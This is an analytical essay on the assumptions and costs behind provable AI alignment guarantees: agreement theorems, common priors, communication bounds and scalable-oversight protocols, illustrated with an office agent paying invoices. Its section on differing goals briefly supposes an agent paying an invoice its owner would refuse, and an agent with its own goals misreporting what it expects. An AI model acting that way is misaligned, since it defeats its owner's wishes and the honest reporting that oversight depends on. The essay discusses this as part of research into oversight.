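# Can provable AI alignment scale? The assumptions behind efficient guarantees and what they cost

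## What a proof of alignment promises

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act as the people they work for intend. Developers mostly approach it by training a model with rewards for behaviour that people approve of, testing it for bad behaviour and correcting what they find. A smaller group of researchers looks for proofs, in work with roots in economics, cryptography and the theory of computation. An alignment guarantee is a theorem that, if a list of assumptions holds, a system will meet a stated goal within a stated error and with a stated chance of failure. Several such theorems exist, but researchers disagree about whether any of them can be carried over from small, well-defined problems to the systems people use.

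An AI agent might run the office of a small firm, where it reads the mail, pays invoices, books travel and tidies the shared files. The owner can give it rules, but she cannot list every situation it will meet. A supplier's bank details might have changed last week, or a folder that looks abandoned might hold the only copy of a contract. She would like some assurance that the agent will do what she wants in those situations too.

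If the agent handles a thousand mock invoices well in testing, she has some evidence that it will handle similar ones well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper in favour of proofs, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that is far from certain, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing. The inference also no longer holds if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the more general point that evaluations can prove that a system has problems but can never prove that it has none.

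### Goal, assumptions and cost

A theorem can hold for all situations at once, including those nobody listed. To prove one, somebody must first state the goal mathematically, and "the agent does what the owner wants" is not yet a mathematical statement. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, starts from a set of possible situations, or states, and a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. For the invoice, let the score be 1 if the owner would want it paid and 0 if she would not. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the owner and agent come to expect scores within ε of each other.

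The goal here is agreement, so if the owner is wrong about the invoice, an agent that agrees with her is wrong too. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, deliberately chose the human's view as the standard. Nayebi (2025) explains in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the same work, that people often struggle to specify what they want but can still recognise it. Other theorems have other goals, such as a correct answer to a yes-or-no question or a rule that the system never breaks. A goal can also be narrow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. A proof that the office agent never pays more than 500 euros without a signature would be a real guarantee, but it would not help with the contract folder.

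Many of the assumptions concern what the parties believe. A prior is the set of probabilities someone gives to the possible states before seeing any private evidence. A posterior is the set of probabilities they give after seeing it. An expectation is the average of the scores, each weighted by the probability of its state.

Suppose the owner thinks that 90% of invoices from new suppliers are genuine, while the agent, which learned from other firms' mail, thinks 99% are. Both see that one such supplier has just changed its bank details, and both know that this happens with 2% of genuine invoices and 50% of fraudulent ones. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of those two rates, which is 0.04. The owner's odds that the invoice is genuine fall from 9 to 1 to 0.36 to 1, a probability of 26%. The agent's fall from 99 to 1 to 3.96 to 1, a probability of 80%. Since a genuine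 invoice scores 1 and a fraudulent one 0, these probabilities are also their expected scores. They saw the same evidence and neither made a mistake in reasoning, yet the agent would probably pay an invoice that the owner would stop. Anyone who wants to prove that the two will agree quickly has to assume that this gap doesn't exist or account for the work needed to close it.

Other assumptions concern the agents' abilities. Nayebi's basic theorem lets the priors differ, but it assumes that agents calculate perfectly, that their computation uses no resources, and that their messages arrive undistorted. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study a method in which two AI models argue before a much weaker judge. They assume the models can write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis could check, and they acknowledge this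 as a limitation. When an assumption of this kind fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the agent in the office.

If checking the agent takes the owner longer than doing the work herself, she has no reason to use it, even if the proof is sound.

### What the theorems count

An upper bound on the resources a task needs is an amount that some method provably never exceeds. A lower bound is an amount that no method in a stated class can always stay below. Nayebi's main upper bound holds for every choice of states, scores and priors. His most general lower bound holds for at least one such choice, on which any protocol, meaning any rule for who sends what and when, must exchange at least a certain number of bits. Proving it therefore requires only one bad instance.

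Both kinds of result describe the worst case, the hardest instance that the theorem allows, however rarely it occurs. An average-case result describes the typical amount of work, which requires specifying how often each instance occurs. For the office agent, this means knowing what sort of mail the firm gets.

Different theorems measure the required resources in different units. Some measure communication, in messages or bits. Nayebi uses messages for his upper bounds and bits for his lower bounds, because a message in one of his protocols is a real number, which might take infinitely many bits to write out. Comparing the two kinds of bounds requires converting them to the same unit.

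Other proofs concern how many samples an agent needs. An agent with limited computing power cannot average over every state, so it draws some states at random and averages over those. Rare events take many draws to find, and an agent needs about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

Computing time also matters, both for the system that does the work and for whoever checks it. Human judgments are often the scarcest resource. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure three things for each debate protocol: the running time of the debating models, the running time of the verifier, and the number of questions the verifier asks humans to judge. Their motivating example is a model that drafts a legal contract. If the number of questions is constant, a person reads a few sentences however long the contract is, while the models' work grows with its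 length.

A method can be efficient by one of these measures and much less so by another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which a verifier checks an AI model's answer and can return the model to an earlier state, so that it forgets what the verifier has asked since. In tests on computations with up to 2^26 (about 67 million) calls to an outside judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls. The saving in running time was smaller. Excluding a one-time preparation, checking was faster than redoing the computation only from about seven million calls on, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The judge was a small program that recognises handwritten digits. If it had been a person, the saving in calls would have mattered far more than the saving in time.

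### Thirty yes-or-no features

In complexity theory, a method is usually called efficient if the resources it needs grow at most polynomially (like n² or n³), rather than exponentially (like 2^n), with the length n of the problem's description. This distinction matters for most of what follows because the natural measure of a task is D, the number of states it can present, and D is usually exponential in n.

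An invoice might have 30 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the supplier is new, whether the bank details changed, and whether the amount is above last month's. If every combination can occur, there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible states, even though each invoice takes only 30 bits to describe.

If a method sends one message per state, the number of messages is linear in D and therefore exponential in the number of features. With 30 features, which is a very thin description of an office, the exchange would take 34 years at one message a second. A 31st feature would double that, whereas a method that needed n² messages for n features would go from 900 to 961. With 60 features, the exchange would take more than 36 years even at a billion messages a second. Nayebi's upper bound for perfect reasoners contains a term that is linear in D.

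A task with a billion states can still be easy to sample from if its 30 features are also statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Thirty probabilities then describe the whole distribution. An agent that learns some of the features can hold them fixed and draw each of the others with a weighted coin toss, so one sample takes about 30 steps and doesn't require a list of all the states. Nayebi used this example in the earlier version of his paper, but added that real problems are unlikely to factor so neatly. D measures how hard a task is for someone who can exploit no pattern in it. Real tasks have some pattern, and much of the dispute is about how much of it a proof can use.

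### Three readings of the same theorems

Some researchers conclude that guarantees cannot scale because the assumptions behind them fail in practice. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may have solutions under restricted conditions, but denies that these can extend to open-ended use. Proofs about a system's effects hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions change its surroundings. He regards having a sufficiently accurate model of an open and changing environment as a strong assumption in itself. He also does not think that failures are tolerable just because they are rare. If an agent fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it fails about ten times a day.

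Many oversight methods split a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single person can judge each one clearly and correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this reliance on human judgment is a problem in AI safety research, where experts are likely to still disagree about some of the subtasks. The paper leaves open how often that happens.

Nayebi's bounds lend this pessimism some support. His agents are rational, have unlimited computing power and hear each other perfectly. If agreement is hard even for them, he argues, it can only be harder for real people and real models. The argument has a gap, because his bounds assume ideal agents but worst-case tasks. The reasoners in a real office are worse than his agents, which makes agreement harder, but their tasks may well be much easier, which would have the opposite effect.

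Nayebi still calls alignment "tractable in principle", provided that people limit the number of objectives and exploit the structure of the task. Engineers can then treat the theorems' assumptions as specifications. Guan and colleagues take this approach. Efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that depend on black-box judgments, so they prove their result for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small share of those judgments is wrong. For the firm, this means arranging the agent's work so that no single judgment decides the outcome. That is hard for some tasks, since one wrong answer about the contract folder is enough to lose the contract.

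Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Once an assumption is explicit, we can estimate the risk of relying on it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of one in ten thousand per step, that bound is about 90% over a thousand steps and 61% over five thousand. An owner can decide whether to accept that risk, but critics would ask how she arrived at the value of ε.

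A different objection is that worst-case theorems have little bearing on ordinary tasks, however one reads their assumptions. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems, for which no known method is efficient on every instance. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned which instances tend to occur in nature. On that view, the office agent doesn't need to master a billion combinations of features if a few thousand make up nearly all the mail.

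Learning has weaknesses too. In another worst-case result, Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems, a learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts from the judge force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. The mail also does not always arrive at random, because a fraudster chooses the features of an invoice and will look for a combination that the agent has never seen.

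How much weight to give the worst case may depend on whether anything is searching for it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, drew a similar distinction in an October 2025 keynote, which *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarises. Alignment may be a security problem, in which developers defend against an adversary, or a navigation problem, in which they search for a region where training reliably produces good behaviour. In Irving's view, nobody yet knows which it is.

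## What a shared prior buys

The owner and her agent ended up 54 points apart on the invoice because they started from different priors. If they had started from the same prior and differed only in what they had seen, they could not have gone on disagreeing openly. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, an event becomes common knowledge between two people if they both watch it happen and see each other watching.

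### Four kinds of invoice

Aumann's paper gives an example with four equally likely states, which could be four kinds of invoice. In this version, every genuine new supplier has a recent contract in the firm's files, and nobody else does.

| State | Supplier | Invoice | Recent contract on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | genuine | no |
| 2 | old | fraudulent | no |
| 3 | new | fraudulent | no |
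| 4 | new | genuine | yes |

The owner remembers whether she has dealt with a supplier before, so she can tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. The agent only looks for a recent contract, so it can tell state 4 from the other three. Each of these divisions of the states into groups is called a knowledge partition. The owner or agent knows which group the true state is in, but can't tell the states within that group apart.

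The true state is 1. The owner puts the chance that the invoice is genuine at 1/2, and the agent, with three states still possible, puts it at 1/3. The agent knows that the owner would assign 1/2 with either kind of supplier. The owner knows that an old supplier has no recent contract, so the agent must assign 1/3. Aumann chose the example because they know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Their posteriors are not yet common knowledge, because the agent can't rule out state 3, in which the owner would be unsure whether the agent assigned 1/3 or 1.

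The owner and the agent now announce their numbers in turn. The owner says 1/2, and the agent learns nothing from it. The agent says 1/3, so both can now openly rule out state 4. If the supplier were new, the owner would then conclude that the invoice was fraudulent and say 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, and this time the agent can infer from it that the supplier is old, so it rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

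The proof of the general theorem uses the smallest set of states that is common knowledge, which at the end of this exchange consists of states 1 and 2. This set is made up of whole groups from the owner's partition. If her posterior is common knowledge, it is the same in each of those groups, so it equals the average score over the whole set. The same is true of the agent's posterior, so both posteriors are averages of the same scores over the same set with the same weights, and must be equal. With two different priors the weights differ, and the last step fails.

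*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that an exchange like this always ends in agreement if both partitions have finitely many groups. But for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree.

They may also agree on a worse answer than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose the owner and the agent each know a different yes-or-no fact, each settled by a separate coin toss, and the invoice is genuine exactly when the two facts match. Both put the probability that it is genuine at 1/2 and stop there, although comparing facts would have settled the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare because they depend on exact coincidences. If the agent's fact were yes 51% of the time, the owner would say 0.51 if hers were yes and 0.49 if it were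 no, so the agent could infer her fact and work out the answer.

### About a thousand messages

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior who announce their expectations in turn will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, or about 17 minutes at one a second. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it is the same for an invoice with 60 features as for one with 30. Before proving this, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson initially suspected that honest, rational people disagree because a conversation that must eventually end in agreement could still take too long.

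These messages are real numbers, so Aaronson also gave a version with two bits per message. The agents imagine an observer who shares their prior and hears everything they say, but has no private evidence. Each agent calculates what this observer would expect and reports only whether its own expectation is clearly higher, clearly lower or about the same. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to optimize, is 3,072. For ε = δ = 0.1, the proof guarantees agreement within about three million messages, which would take five weeks at one message a second.

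The average square of an agent's expectation, taken over all states and weighted by the prior, shows why the conversation is short. New information raises the expectation in some states and lowers it in others, which leaves the average expectation unchanged but raises the average square. In the invoice example, the average square is 1/4 for the owner at the start, 1/3 for the agent, and 3/8 for the owner after she has heard the agent's number. It then stays at 3/8 because they agree.

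Each rise in the average square equals the average squared gap between the number just announced and the listener's new expectation. If that gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². Because every expectation lies between 0 and 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

A different protocol sometimes needs far fewer messages. Aaronson constructed a case in which every announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the usual exchange takes almost 1/ε² messages. A protocol that adds more and more random noise to what the agents reveal settles the same case in two messages. Aaronson also extended the result to N agents in a network, with a bound on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the most steps a message needs to get from any agent to any other. There is also a version for agents with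 limited computing power, but Aaronson calls it impractical.

The bound is this low partly because Aaronson's agents only have to agree with each other. They can stop once they both estimate 1/2, even if neither has learned much about the invoice. By contrast, two parties who each hold n bits and want to estimate a random function of all of them typically have to exchange on the order of n bits.

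The probability 1 − δ is also calculated from the shared prior, so strictly speaking the theorem shows that both agents expect, before they talk, to agree. If their prior is badly wrong, they may face cases they both thought almost impossible. A fraudster would try those cases, and Aaronson saw little hope of proving anything about them.

### What else the proof relies on

Honest reports and correct updating matter as much as the prior. The agent could rule out state 3 only because it trusted the owner to work out that such an invoice was fraudulent and to say so. If she might have said 1/2 anyway, through carelessness or to hide something, the agent would have learned nothing from her second announcement. Aumann thought people who respect each other's judgment might still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

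Each agent also has to know what the other could have seen. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, and both start out thinking every bias equally likely. Someone who tosses it once and gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who tosses it four times and gets three heads. If the two people report 2/3 and 1/3, and both know that each has tossed the coin once, they move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed it, each may reasonably give their own tosses more weight.

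Aumann solved this by making the number of tosses part of the state. The theorem then applies again, but the prior has to cover both the coin and what each person might know. The owner therefore needs probabilities for everything the agent might have picked up in training. Aaronson left open the related puzzle of how a brain that stores n bits can reason about all the possible states of another brain of the same size.

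Sharing a prior may not be enough to rule out open disagreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, pointed out that Aumann's proof also requires it to be common knowledge which prior two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule and only on true information, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructed cases in which all of this is true but some part of it is not common knowledge, and two people with the same prior can openly disagree. So if an agent had exactly its owner's prior, she would also have to know that it did, it would have to know that she knew, and so on. That seems hard to achieve while nobody can read a model's prior off its weights.

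### The dispute over common priors

The economist John Harsanyi, who introduced the common prior in his work on games, argued that two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he didn't think the evidence was conclusive.

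Aaronson gave a further argument for Harsanyi's side, drawing on work by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps a teacher or a choice of career. Before that influence they had the same prior, and they have since updated it on different experiences. Some differences may come from people's genes, but then it is hard to see why anyone should trust the prior that their own genes happened to give them. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, made a version of this argument precise. If two Bayesians believe that whatever produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's, their priors must be the same.

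The best-known objection to the common prior uses Aumann's theorem as evidence against it. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argued that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that makes this impossible will fail to explain important features of the world. He also asked why economists let people have their own preferences but were reluctant to let them have their own probabilities. Lederman's work doesn't affect that question, but it weakens the argument from public disagreement, because one of the theorem's other assumptions could be at fault.

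Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) questions what a common prior means. If the model only describes people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then they never held the prior, and it is unclear what it means to assume a common one. If they did once hold it, Gul thought the resulting theory was no longer Bayesian. Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) addresses how to interpret the assumption when there was no earlier stage. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* sets out one answer using bets. With finitely many states, people's current beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which all of them would expect to gain in every state. I think this definition suits AI systems better because it doesn't depend on an earlier stage, and an AI system may never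 have held beliefs before seeing evidence.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether two parties share a prior. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) considers beliefs about the world, beliefs about the other person's beliefs, and so on up to any fixed number of levels. As long as the two priors rule out the same states, some model with a common prior fits all of those beliefs equally well. The owner could therefore question her agent at length, find that they disagree, and still be unable to rule out that they share a prior and have different private evidence.

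### Priors that nearly match

Hellman also measured how far people are from having a common prior. For each person, he takes all the priors that could have produced their present beliefs. Two people have a common prior if their sets of priors overlap. Otherwise, he takes the closest pair of priors, one from each set, adds up the differences in probability over all states, and divides by the number of people to get the prior distance.

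People can have a prior distance of zero even if they started from different priors. In one of Hellman's examples, two players start from different priors over eight states. Each then receives private information that narrows the possibilities to a few states, which that player now considers equally likely. A single prior that gave every state a probability of 1/8 would have led to these same beliefs, so Aumann's theorem applies.

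Hellman proved that if two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most the prior distance. Before the bank details changed, the owner thought 90% of such invoices were genuine and 10% fraudulent, while the agent thought 99% and 1%. The differences add up to 0.18, and the prior distance is half of that, 0.09. Nayebi's ν is the same measure without the halving, so it would be 0.18. The owner's and the agent's probabilities differ by 0.09, which is the most the theorem allows.

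A small prior distance over all the firm's mail can hide a large one in a rare kind of case. The owner and agent were 9 points apart before they saw the new bank details and 54 points apart afterwards. Hellman concluded that more information can never increase disagreement of this kind, but the proof covers situations where the only event that is common knowledge is the whole set of states. When both have openly seen that the details changed, the change is also common knowledge, so we have to recalculate the distance for such invoices alone, which gives 0.54.

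Hellman also proved that enough additional information always brings the prior distance to zero, and Nayebi's protocol for agents without a common prior builds on that result.

### Do people and language models share priors?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is some reason to expect their priors to resemble ours. A model trained on many accounts of suppliers and frauds has probably learned roughly how often people think fraud occurs. On Harsanyi's view, any remaining difference between the beliefs of a rational model and a rational owner comes from different information, such as the model's training text or the owner's experience with her suppliers, and they could resolve it by talking.

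This argument has several problems. Training text comes from many people with different priors, so a model might at best learn some mixture of them, while the agent works for one particular owner. People also write about some things more often than others, and a fraud is more likely to be written up than an invoice that was in order. Hanson's condition looks doubtful here too, because the owner has little reason to think the process that formed her prior could as easily have given her the model's. Aaronson suggested tracing two people's priors back to a shared starting point, but that doesn't work here because a network with random weights has no beliefs for the owner to share.

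Comparing a model's answers with people's on ordinary questions would only partly show how close their priors are. For invoices with unchanged bank details, the owner's probability is about 95% and the agent's about 99%, so a test based mainly on such invoices would suggest that their priors are close. Giving both the same unusual evidence and comparing how far their probabilities move would be more informative. Theorists can avoid relying on a shared prior either by allowing different priors and accepting a longer conversation, or by requiring only calibration, which means that each prediction is right on average over the cases in which it is made.

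### Agreeing on facts and wanting different things

Aumann's theorem is about two people estimating the probability of the same event, and Aaronson's is about agents estimating the expectation of the same function. Neither theorem deals with agents that care about different things. The owner and agent might both put the chance that an invoice is genuine at 80%. She would hold back payment because she can't afford to lose the money, while the agent might pay because it was trained to clear the inbox quickly. More messages about whether the invoice is genuine would not help, since they already agree on the probability.

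Part of the problem becomes a question of fact if the state includes what the owner wants and the score is 1 when she would approve of the payment. Uncertainty about her wishes is then uncertainty about the state, so the theorems apply. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping them, treats goals in a similar way. Nayebi lists it among the approaches that assume a common prior.

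But an agent can know that the owner would disapprove of paying the invoice and still pay it. If the agent has its own goals, it may also have a reason to misreport what it expects, and then the assumption of honest reports fails too.

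## The cost of agreement for agents with unlimited computing power

The owner and her agent have different priors, so neither Aumann's theorem nor Aaronson's bound of about a thousand messages applies to them. Nayebi set out to bound the cost of agreement in that situation. His framework, ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective has its own set of at most D states and its own function that scores each state from 0 to 1. Each agent has its own prior and knowledge partition, and all the partitions are common knowledge. The agents ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agree once, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

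An objective can rate quality, but it can also indicate whether a particular action is best. If the score is 1 in the states where paying the invoice is the best action and 0 in the rest, agents who agree on the score also largely agree on what to do. All the agents use the same score function, so they can only disagree about which state they are in. Since they have unlimited computing power, the bounds measure only communication.

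### Human raters and AI agents

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Nayebi matches each part of his framework to a part of this process. The objectives might be helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The agents are the AI systems and the raters, who may be generalists or experts. A message is one judgment, such as a choice between two answers, a rating on a scale or a safety flag. A state is a prompt or a course of action, with a record of the tools the model used. Every rare hazard the model might meet adds states, which increases D.

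In the office example, N would be 3, counting the owner, her bookkeeper and the agent. If they have to agree on which invoices to pay and which letters are confidential, M = 2.

The match between Nayebi's setup and RLHF is loose in that a rater usually judges an answer once and hears nothing back, while his agents hear each other's expectations and revise their own many times. He describes RLHF as single-shot and wants researchers to design protocols with more turns.

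### From messages to a common prior

Nayebi gives an explicit algorithm to prove that agreement is achievable, but does not intend it to be run. The algorithm handles the objectives one at a time.

The agents begin by sending each other their expected scores. Each message can refine the recipient's partition, as when the agent ruled out state 3 in Aumann's example. The messages travel along two trees that connect all the agents, one leading outward from a chosen agent and one leading back to it. Information from any agent therefore reaches all the others within a number of messages proportional to N.

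After each round, the algorithm checks whether a single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs. If an agent can't tell two states apart, any prior that fits her beliefs must give them the same probability ratio as her posterior does. The algorithm searches for one distribution that satisfies these ratios for every agent. The agents keep exchanging messages until such a distribution exists, then all adopt it and continue with Aaronson's exchange until they agree.

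The number of rounds depends on D, the number of states, because D limits how often an agent can refine its partition. An agent can make at most D − 1 refinements, going from one group containing every state to D groups of one state each, so N agents can make at most N(D − 1) in total. If no more than about N messages pass between one refinement and the next, the total is on the order of N²D. By then every agent knows the exact state, so their priors no longer matter.

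This argument doesn't work for the invoice whose bank details changed. On the same evidence, the owner thinks the invoice is 26% likely to be genuine and the agent thinks it is 80% likely, so no single prior fits both. When the owner announces 26%, the agent learns nothing, because she would have announced 26% whether the invoice was genuine or not. She learns nothing from the agent's 80% either. However many times they exchange these numbers, the check would fail.

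Nayebi's proof relies on the lemma that agents who still disagree will soon learn something from each other's messages. This is true when they have a common prior, because Aumann's theorem then rules out open disagreement. With different priors, two agents can disagree openly and have nothing left to tell each other. The next lemma, that the agents will reach a common prior, holds "with probability 1" over their possible posteriors. That would allow for rare exceptions, but any two different probabilities cause the same problem.

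The upper bound therefore seems to need the further assumption that the exchange keeps giving at least one party new facts about the state until a common prior fits their beliefs. Hellman's result, which this part of the proof builds on, concerns additional information in general, which may have to come from outside the conversation. For example, the owner could call the supplier on a number she has used before. If the supplier confirms the new bank details, the owner and the agent will both be nearly certain that the invoice is genuine, whatever their priors were. Without the call, they could compromise on 53%, but neither would have learned anything.

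### Four billion messages

With that assumption, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)).

The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The D term covers the search for a common prior, and the N⁷ term covers the agreement that follows.

For one objective, two agents, 30 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, the D term is 4 × 2^30, or about 4.3 billion messages, which would take 136 years at one message per second. The N⁷ term is 128/0.0001, or 1.28 million messages, which would take 15 days at the same rate. The D term is larger than the N⁷ term when there are 19 or more features.

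With more agents, the N⁷ term can exceed the D term. Ten agents with five objectives and the same 30 features would have a D term of about 540 billion and an N⁷ term of 12.5 trillion. The power of seven comes from some pessimistic choices. Nayebi wants all pairs to agree at once, so he allows each pair a failure probability of only δ/N². He also assumes the worst possible network, a ring in which a message may have to pass through every other agent. If all ten agents were connected to one central agent, no message would need more than two steps, and the N⁷ term would fall by a factor of about 25.

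Another part of the N⁷ term comes from δ. Nayebi divides by δ², whereas Aaronson divides by δ. Since δ is less than 1, squaring it makes the bound looser but still valid. With a single power of δ, the same steps would give M²N⁵/(ε²δ), which is 32,000 messages for the owner and her agent instead of 1.28 million.

Nayebi proved the same bound for two-bit messages like those in Aaronson's second version. He considers this version closer to real systems because language models also communicate in discrete symbols.

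The D term is so large because the agents only exchange expected scores. They could instead tell each other what they know. An agent's private information is the group of states it knows it is in. With 2^30 states there are at most 2^30 groups, so naming one takes at most 30 bits. After 60 bits, the owner and her agent would have the same information, and with a common prior they would agree perfectly. If they still disagreed, they would have no more information about the invoice to exchange, so the remaining billions of messages could not help.

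People can't usually express everything they know in 30 bits, but they can easily rate an answer, so exchanging scores is a more realistic picture of how they supervise models. However, the theorem is about agents with unlimited computing power, which don't share this human limit.

### Three lower bounds

Nayebi needs lower bounds to show that alignment is hard in itself. He proves one for all protocols and two for narrower classes. The table gives each bound up to a constant factor, with an example for 100 objectives, two agents, ε = 0.01, 2^30 states and a prior distance ν of 0.18, the distance between the owner's and the agent's priors before the bank details changed.

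| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any | MN² log(1/ε) | about 2,700 |
| Smooth | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | about 2,700 |
| Canonical-equality, with bounded updates | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | about 77 billion |

The bound for all protocols also applies to randomized ones, however much computing power the agents have. For 100 objectives it is small. It comes to 2,700 bits, or about 330 characters of plain text, so two agents could in principle agree by exchanging a short paragraph. The bound becomes large only when M, the number of objectives, is large. With 2^30 objectives it is about 28.5 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A person answering one yes-or-no question a second would need 900 years to supply that many bits, though a computer with a good connection could send them in under a minute.

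A protocol is smooth if the agents' beliefs, once they agree, are no further apart than their priors were, up to a small margin that depends on δ. The resulting bound, which Nayebi calls a strict improvement, adds ν to log(1/ε). Here ν is at most 1, and log(1/ε) is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so the addition at most doubles the general bound. In the example it adds 72 bits, and the two bounds are practically the same.

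Only the last bound contains D, and it has the most conditions. The agents must first look for a common prior by satisfying the ratio equations described above, which Nayebi calls canonical equalities. Their partitions must also link any two states by exactly one chain, in which at least one agent can't tell each state from the next. Each bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor β.

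The limit on β excludes a good deal, though Nayebi considers it mild because people and models tend to change their minds gradually. News of changed bank details is 25 times as likely with a fraudulent invoice as with a genuine one, so with β = 3 an agent would need at least three bits to pass it on. No message, however long, could rule a state out completely. Yet the owner and agent in Aumann's example reached agreement by ruling states out, and an agent would name the group of states it is in the same way. The 60-bit exchange breaks the limit, so the bound of 77 billion bits does not apply to it. The factor D measures the communication needed to persuade someone by small steps across a billion states. That may well describe a long series of ratings, but not an agent forwarding a signed contract.

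In his online summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025), Nayebi describes the lower bounds as "(reasonably) tight", meaning that the upper bounds are close to them. The paper claims this for the restricted class, where the upper and lower bounds match up to an added polynomial term. For protocols in general, the bounds are far apart. With one objective, two agents, 2^30 states and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 13 bits, while the D term of the upper bound is 4.3 billion messages.

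### Does every pair have to talk?

All three lower bounds contain the factor N², which comes from counting pairs of agents. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) proved the general bound with an example. In it, each agent holds a private number drawn from a uniform common prior, and the score is a scaled sum of those numbers. Two agents need on the order of log(1/ε) bits to agree on such a score, and the proof multiplies this number of bits by the number of pairs.

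Suppose ten colleagues each privately rate a supplier between 0 and 1 and want to know their average rating. They can find it without all 45 pairs talking if they arrange themselves in a tree, with one person at the top. Starting from the bottom, each person rounds their own rating to the nearest hundredth, adds it to the totals they have received and passes the result up. The person at the top then sends the final total back down the tree. This takes nine messages up and nine down, or 2(N − 1) messages for N people. Rounding shifts the average by at most 0.005, so everybody's expectation of the average ends up within 0.01 of everybody else's.

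The total is a whole number of hundredths between 0 and 1,000, so each message needs only ten bits and the exchange takes 180. With a thousand colleagues, each message needs 17 bits and the exchange takes about 34,000. The number of bits has grown 190-fold, while N² has grown 10,000-fold. No constant factor can account for that difference, so a sum of private numbers doesn't require N² log(1/ε) bits. The multiplication counts each pair separately, although one message up the tree serves many pairs. Nayebi's own algorithm sends its messages along two such trees.

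The example also has a smaller flaw, since with more than two agents the sum as he scaled it can exceed 1. Dividing by N fixes this, and the tree still needs just as little communication.

A different example might still require N² bits. The tree works because one number, the total, gives every agent the answer. Agents with different priors could draw different conclusions from the same total, and each might then need information that is useless to the others. Nayebi kept the N² factor in a June 2026 talk, describing it as the number of pairs of agents. To justify it, a proof would need a hard case where messages can't be shared this way, or an argument that also applies to the tree.

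The N² factor doesn't matter much for the owner and her single agent, because with N = 2 there is only one pair. Nayebi gives it less weight than M. In his online summary, he points out that people mostly want AI systems to agree with them and care less about agreement between the systems, which would reduce N² to N.

### Bits from pretraining

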